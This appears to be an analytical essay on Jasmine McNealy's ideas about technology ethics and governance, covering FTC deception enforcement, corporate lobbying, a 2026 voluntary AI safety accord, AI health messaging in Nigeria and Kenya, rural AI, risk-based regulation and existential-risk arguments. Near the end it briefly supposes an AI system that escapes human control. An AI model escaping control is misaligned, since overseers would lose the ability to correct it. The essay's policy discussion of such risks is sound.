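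The FTC does not have to prove a company intended to deceive anyone. McNealy's summary in *Technology Ethics in Action* is slightly looser than the FTC's standard, because she writes that regulators can step in when a rational person "could be deceived", while the FTC asks whether deception is likely.

An FTC case over Google's promise not to be evil would probably fail at the first step, because reasonable people disagree about what is evil and the agency could hardly show that the promise was false. McNealy's invented promise about the humanity of all people has the same weakness. But if a company promises never to give video to the police without a warrant, one disclosure without a warrant proves the promise false, and privacy-minded customers may well have bought the product because of that promise.

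The FTC's case against IntelliVision shows the difference. The company advertised that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this, and in January 2025 finalised an order forbidding unsupported claims about accuracy or bias. McNealy criticised Amazon's page for Rekognition for leaving out bias, but she quotes no comparable claim from it. The FTC can also act on omissions, but it would have to show that Amazon misled buyers by praising the software's accuracy without mentioning its uneven error rates.

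The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims about what AI can do. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. In April it accused Workado of claiming 98 per cent accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that was 53 per cent accurate in an independent test. But in December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed customer reviews with no basis in fact. The FTC said the complaint was legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. The Rytr case concerned what others might do with the tool, so the reversal did not change the rule against a company's own false claims. The same month President Trump gave the agency until March 2026 to explain how deception law applies to AI models and when that law overrides state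 law.

This remedy has two weaknesses that McNealy does not discuss. First, it punishes companies for specific promises that turn out to be false, so a cautious company can protect itself by promising less. Unless legislators also require companies to disclose particular facts, the remedy could encourage the vague codes she dislikes. Second, it mainly protects customers. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring of deceiving its customers by letting employees and contractors watch their private videos, among other failings. The $5.8 million the FTC obtained was for refunds to customers, so passers-by in the videos received none of it.

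### When companies help to write the law

Legislation could cover the passers-by, but companies can shape legislation too. Viljoen raises this objection in her essay in *Technology Ethics in Action*, arguing that critics who contrast toothless ethics with strong law misunderstand law's role. Law already structures the technology industry, including the practices its critics hate. She reports that in Virginia, Amazon increased its political donations tenfold over four years before legislators passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington state, its lobbyists got their own wording into a 2017 law on biometric data, which had little direct effect on Amazon's business.

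Companies can also use obedience to the law as a defence. In 2017, after allegations of sexual harassment, Uber hired a former US attorney general to investigate its workplace and replaced its chief executive. Viljoen argues that this made Uber look law-abiding while it kept using the pricing methods that squeezed its drivers.

McNealy could accept most of this, because her history of property also describes how law entrenched inequality. Participation becomes more important to her argument as a result, since laws written without the affected groups may protect the industry instead. But lobbying is also a form of participation, and Amazon can afford far more of it than a neighbourhood group can. McNealy's proposal needs a way to keep the better-funded side from dominating, and neither of her texts provides one.

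Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, are more specific about what the law should contain. The four legal writers share McNealy's view that technology is not neutral, and write that "ownership is not the answer". They regard transparency and the correction of bias as useful foundations for stronger rules, but consider self-imposed codes of ethics ineffective without outside sanctions. They want companies that deploy AI to owe duties of loyalty and care to the people exposed to it. They also want rules on design, a right for individuals to sue and outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

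Hartzog and colleagues' essay raises two problems for McNealy's remedies. An educational code would tell people more about a system, but the essay argues that seeing inside a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it, and that disclosure burdens individuals with interpreting what they see. Hartzog and colleagues also point out that a less biased system can be more dangerous, because it is more attractive to powerful people who might abuse it. If Amazon had corrected the bias McNealy complained about in Rekognition, police forces would have had a better surveillance tool, and legislators would still have had to decide whether the police should have it.

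### The White House accord of September 2026

American policy has recently relied heavily on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

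There is a reasonable case for such an agreement. Six competitors accepted the same commitments on one day, while a statute could take years. Auditors may discover problems that legislators do not yet know how to describe. The White House is also considering whether to make the framework binding later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

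The accord is also more precise than an aspirational code, because the companies agreed to external as well as internal audits. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an outside auditor. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved a model when none had, the FTC could treat that as an ordinary false claim. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that only failed to hire an auditor, because it would have to show that the broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them.

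Earlier voluntary commitments have had mixed results. Sixteen companies made commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on the public evidence that it had kept them. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 per cent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public benefits little from promises that outsiders cannot verify.

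*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the new accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." McNealy would also ask who took part. The photographs show technology executives around a White House table. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could give affected groups a voice if he appoints any of their members. He also supported building data centres quickly despite nearby communities' concerns, and promised that the companies would benefit those areas.

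## Harms to communities and the contrast with risk-centred governance

Most of McNealy's evidence about technology comes from single examples. The main exception is *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, a study she wrote with Yewande Addie, a media and communications scholar. They compared 120 public health messages from Nigeria and Kenya. "Epistemic justice" concerns whose knowledge counts as legitimate. The study appeared in July 2025 in the series *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

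Eighty of the messages came from health ministries and local organisations, and the other 40 came from two AI systems, ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H. The World Health Organization launched S.A.R.A.H., a prototype chatbot, in April 2024 to answer basic health questions in eight languages. All the messages dealt with vaccine hesitancy or maternal health. Using what they called comparative narrative analysis, Addie and McNealy examined how each message reflected or excluded local knowledge, gendered perspectives and local forms of storytelling.

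The AI messages contained more cultural references than the human campaigns, which surprised the researchers, but many of the references were shallow and some were wrong. Farming metaphors might suit villagers but put off people in cities. Some messages had language errors and some images had warped faces. Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, an account of the study for general readers, quotes an AI-written post for young Kenyans, "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!", which addressed the fear that vaccines damage fertility. S.A.R.A.H. was medically precise but stiff. It sometimes gave incomplete answers or needed a reset, and its avatar was a white woman. ChatGPT wrote livelier messages that sometimes misjudged the culture.

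The human campaigns were more accurate, but they relied on Western medical authority and made little use of community knowledge. Nearly all the messages from both sources treated people as passive recipients of expert advice. The researchers concluded that neither source was better.

Addie and McNealy judged the texts of the messages. They did not measure whether any mother understood a message, believed it or had her child vaccinated, so their study cannot show whether campaigns full of local references worked better than those they criticised for their medical authority. The samples were also small. If the 40 AI messages were spread evenly over two systems, two countries and two topics, each combination had only five. The abstract and the articles for general readers don't include the prompts or explain how the researchers chose the 80 campaign messages, and both could affect the result.

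In *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025) asked 186 people in the United Arab Emirates to rate the clarity and quality of 30 road safety messages, half written by GPT-4 and half by human experts. These ratings don't measure whether the messages lead anyone to drive more carefully.

### What co-design would add

In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, an article on the study's policy lessons, Addie and McNealy (2025) argue that funders and technology companies should have to demonstrate "meaningful community co-design". Traditional health leaders and community representatives would help develop a system, rather than only help introduce a finished one. They also want governments to require local storage of health data, assessments of AI health tools' cultural suitability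 as well as their technical performance, and public consultation before anyone deploys them. They complain that the African Union's 2022 data policy framework "remains aspirational and lacks enforcement power", an objection McNealy had previously made to company codes.

The study shows a gap that co-design might fill, but it had no separate group of co-designed messages, so it can't show that co-design fills it. *Reframing vaccine narrative* (2026) gives some idea of what co-design can add. Researchers developed a media campaign with Nigerian parents and caregivers whose children had missed some or all of their vaccinations. Participants described nurses as dismissive, distracted or careless, and this treatment had damaged their trust in vaccination. Comparing the wording of posters would be unlikely to reveal this. The finding also suggests a limit to any message, because good wording can't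 change how nurses behave.

Newer AI models may no longer produce the language errors and warped faces. Better models would not by themselves give patients a say, which the human campaigns had also failed to do.

Addie and McNealy also compare data to natural resources, as McNealy did in writing about Google's Equiano cable. They point to Niger, which revoked a French company's permit to mine uranium, and to Botswana, which renegotiated its diamond agreements with De Beers. They want African countries to assert the same control over data. A comparison of 120 messages provides no evidence about who profits from African data, so this part of their argument needs other support.

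### Rural America

McNealy makes a similar case about the rural United States, which is home to nearly 60 million people. McNealy (2023) argues in *We Need A Policy Agenda for Rural AI* that AI affects rural areas in ways that policymakers in cities may miss. Farmers who use "precision agriculture" constantly send data to equipment companies, which write the terms of service. The data seem to be about soil and crops, but the companies can use them to draw conclusions about the farmers and their communities. Some rural housing authorities also use face recognition on public housing residents. McNealy wants a general federal data protection law and consultation with more rural communities.

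McNealy organised a two-day workshop on rural AI in Gainesville, Florida, in October 2023. *What We're Talking About When We Talk About Rural AI* (Hendrix, 2024) lists topics from internet access to AI's use of natural resources. An AI telehealth service is useless to people without reliable broadband, which nearly 17 per cent of rural residents lacked in 2019. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Shaping AI on Rural Terms*, McNealy asks of communities that want new technology, "do they have the infrastructure to sustain it?"

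Rural America has since become part of a national dispute over data centres. Etelson (2026), in *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech*, reports that developers plan to put two-thirds of future American data centres in rural areas. One family in northern Kentucky refused $26 million for half of its 1,200-acre farm. The case fits McNealy's idea of community harm, since a data centre affects neighbours whether or not they use AI. It also complicates her criticism of property, because the family could refuse only as the land's owner, and neighbours who owned none of it had no veto.

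### Harms treated as risks

The assessments that Addie and McNealy want for health tools are standard in risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules as the estimated likelihood and severity of harm increase. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, such as software for choosing job applicants. It sets light requirements or none for most other systems.

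There are good reasons for risk-centred regulation, which Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, reviews in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) before she criticises the approach. A person harmed by an AI system often can't prove what caused the harm, can't afford experts and may not know that a system was involved. Small harms to many people seldom justify a lawsuit by any one of them. A regulator who acts in advance can change the design of a system before it hurts anyone.

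Kaminski's objection is that lawmakers who describe harms as risks have already made several choices. In the simplest definition, the size of a risk is a product:

risk = probability of an event × measurable harm if it happens

If a recruitment system has an average 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant and 50,000 people apply, the expected harm is 500 wrongful rejections, whether the mistakes are spread evenly or fall almost entirely on disabled applicants. Kaminski writes that this kind of analysis tends to average out differences between people, and that regulators have often taken the average white man as their standard. McNealy makes the same complaint about designers who imagine a typical user.

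Kaminski also argues that risk regulation favours harms that are easy to count, and that experts can present political decisions as technical ones, such as how much unfairness is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. Regulators usually assume that people will use the technology, so they try to repair it, and the rules seldom provide compensation when the repair fails.

One of her examples is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Treating Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than treating white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had received less care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The error cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. The researchers who discovered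 it recommended correcting the algorithm. Kaminski points out that this recommendation treats the problem as a risk to reduce, although particular patients had already missed out on care.

McNealy does not want to abandon risk regulation. Some of her criticism of the AI Act concerns a draft that gave individuals no rights. The final Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation, though it does not itself provide compensation.

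McNealy would disagree with some kinds of risk regulation more than others. Kaminski identifies four models. One is heavily quantitative, one directs a regulator's limited resources towards the largest risks, and one leaves companies to manage their own risks. The fourth is democratic oversight, as in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and hear from the public. McNealy could accept that model with little difficulty, especially if the public could also stop a project.

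### Preventing catastrophe

Existential-risk advocates instead prioritise preventing very capable AI from killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, a signer who is now chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) in August that the probability of extinction is "not zero" and that any more exact figure would be "just me guessing". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability at 10 to 20 per cent.

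This view can overlap with risk-based regulation. The final AI Act, for instance, also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can include a loss of human control. But someone can support graded rules for recruitment software without taking the threat of extinction seriously, and people who do fear extinction may find such rules much too weak.

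McNealy does not discuss existential risk in her 2021 article, her talk on data governance or her 2025 interview with Navaroli, and a search found no statements by her on the subject elsewhere. The first column of the following table is therefore inferred from what she has written about other harms.

| | McNealy | Risk-based regulation | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Affected groups, especially marginalised ones, including non-users | The population as a whole, sometimes with extra protection for certain groups | Everyone alive, and people who might live later |
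| When does it occur? | Now, often as a continuation of past injustice | In the future, though regulators can often estimate it from past cases | Mostly in the future, perhaps only once |
| What evidence is enough? | History, documented harm and the experience of those affected | Tests, audits and estimates of likelihood and severity | Expert judgement, arguments about future systems and tests of current ones |
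| Who decides? | Affected groups, with regulators and legislatures | Regulators and technical bodies, often relying on companies' own assessments | Governments advised by technical experts, in some proposals through a treaty |
| What remedy follows? | Shared decisions, accountability laws and penalties for deception | Bans on a few uses, and repair and monitoring of others | Safety research, tests before release, and limits or a halt on development |

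McNealy cares about harms that have already happened, but she evidently also values warnings about future ones. The counternarratives she calls for would reveal "the risks of technology". She also told Navaroli about monthly Twitter discussions on privacy around 2011, and said that "every bad thing that was predicted during those chats has happened". Those predictions, however, concerned practices that privacy experts could already see developing.

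The best argument for the existential-risk side starts from the fact that extinction is irreversible. McNealy relies on people who can describe what a technology or an institution did to them. Equiano could write about slavery because he survived it, but extinction would leave no one to give an account or sue. People not yet born can't take part in public meetings either. Governments that wait for evidence from victims will therefore act too late to prevent extinction.

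Governments already act on similar reasoning elsewhere. Kaminski notes that American regulators ban new medicines and nuclear reactors by default, and allow them only once their makers show they are safe enough. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to critics who want to set existential risk aside, takes its title from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

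This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. With about eight billion people in the world, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But a chance of one in 100,000 still amounts to 80,000, which would outweigh most of the local harms McNealy describes. If the probability is a guess, as Ibrahim says hers would be, a government that follows this reasoning sets its priorities by guesswork. This is the hidden political choice that Kaminski warns about, on a much larger scale. Irreversibility is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up or who should give it up.

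The two sides can be allies on voluntary governance. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Such an agreement would bind companies far more tightly than the White House accord does. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bourgon also raised "a certain concentration of power concern", separate from extinction, about whoever managed to control a superintelligence. McNealy worries about power too, but she is writing about the power technology companies already have.

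Legislators could pursue both aims. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) call for rules on AI as a technology as well as on particular uses, and they include harms to vulnerable people among the risks. Outside audits, tests before release and duties to report accidents would help against both discrimination and catastrophe.

Addressing one side's concern can still leave people exposed to the danger that worries the other. Engineers might build a surveillance system that always obeys its operators, but McNealy would object if the people under surveillance had no say. A community might help design a fair and popular AI system that later escapes human control.

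### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often accuse existential-risk advocates of distracting from present harms. The 2024 article *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that talk of immediate harms doesn't capture the Global South's problems either. One of its authors has also argued that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk increases investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals". This is close to McNealy's view of Africa, but she has not made the argument herself.

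*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the causal steps that the accusation depends on. Talk of extinction would have to increase excitement about AI and investment in it, and the investment would then have to reduce efforts against current harms. The causation in the first step may be reversed. The release of ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed could have made more people worry about extinction.

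*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a narrower claim, that such warnings make the public care less about present harms. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about AI's dangers and benefits.

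In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose slightly in the first experiment, and there was weak evidence of a rise in the third. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

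One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. On balance, the evidence is against this kind of distraction, at least after a single reading of five headlines.

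Institutions may behave differently from newspaper readers, because a person can worry about two dangers at once, while a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Researchers could study it by tracking grants, hearings and regulators' staffing over several years to see whether work on discrimination shrank as work on catastrophe grew.

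The experiments are also relevant to McNealy's claim that emphasis frames significantly influence public understanding. Headlines that stressed extinction changed opinions about AI only modestly. However, Hoes and Gilardi did not test the frames she criticises, and their participants read one set of headlines once, whereas a company can repeat its description of a product for years.
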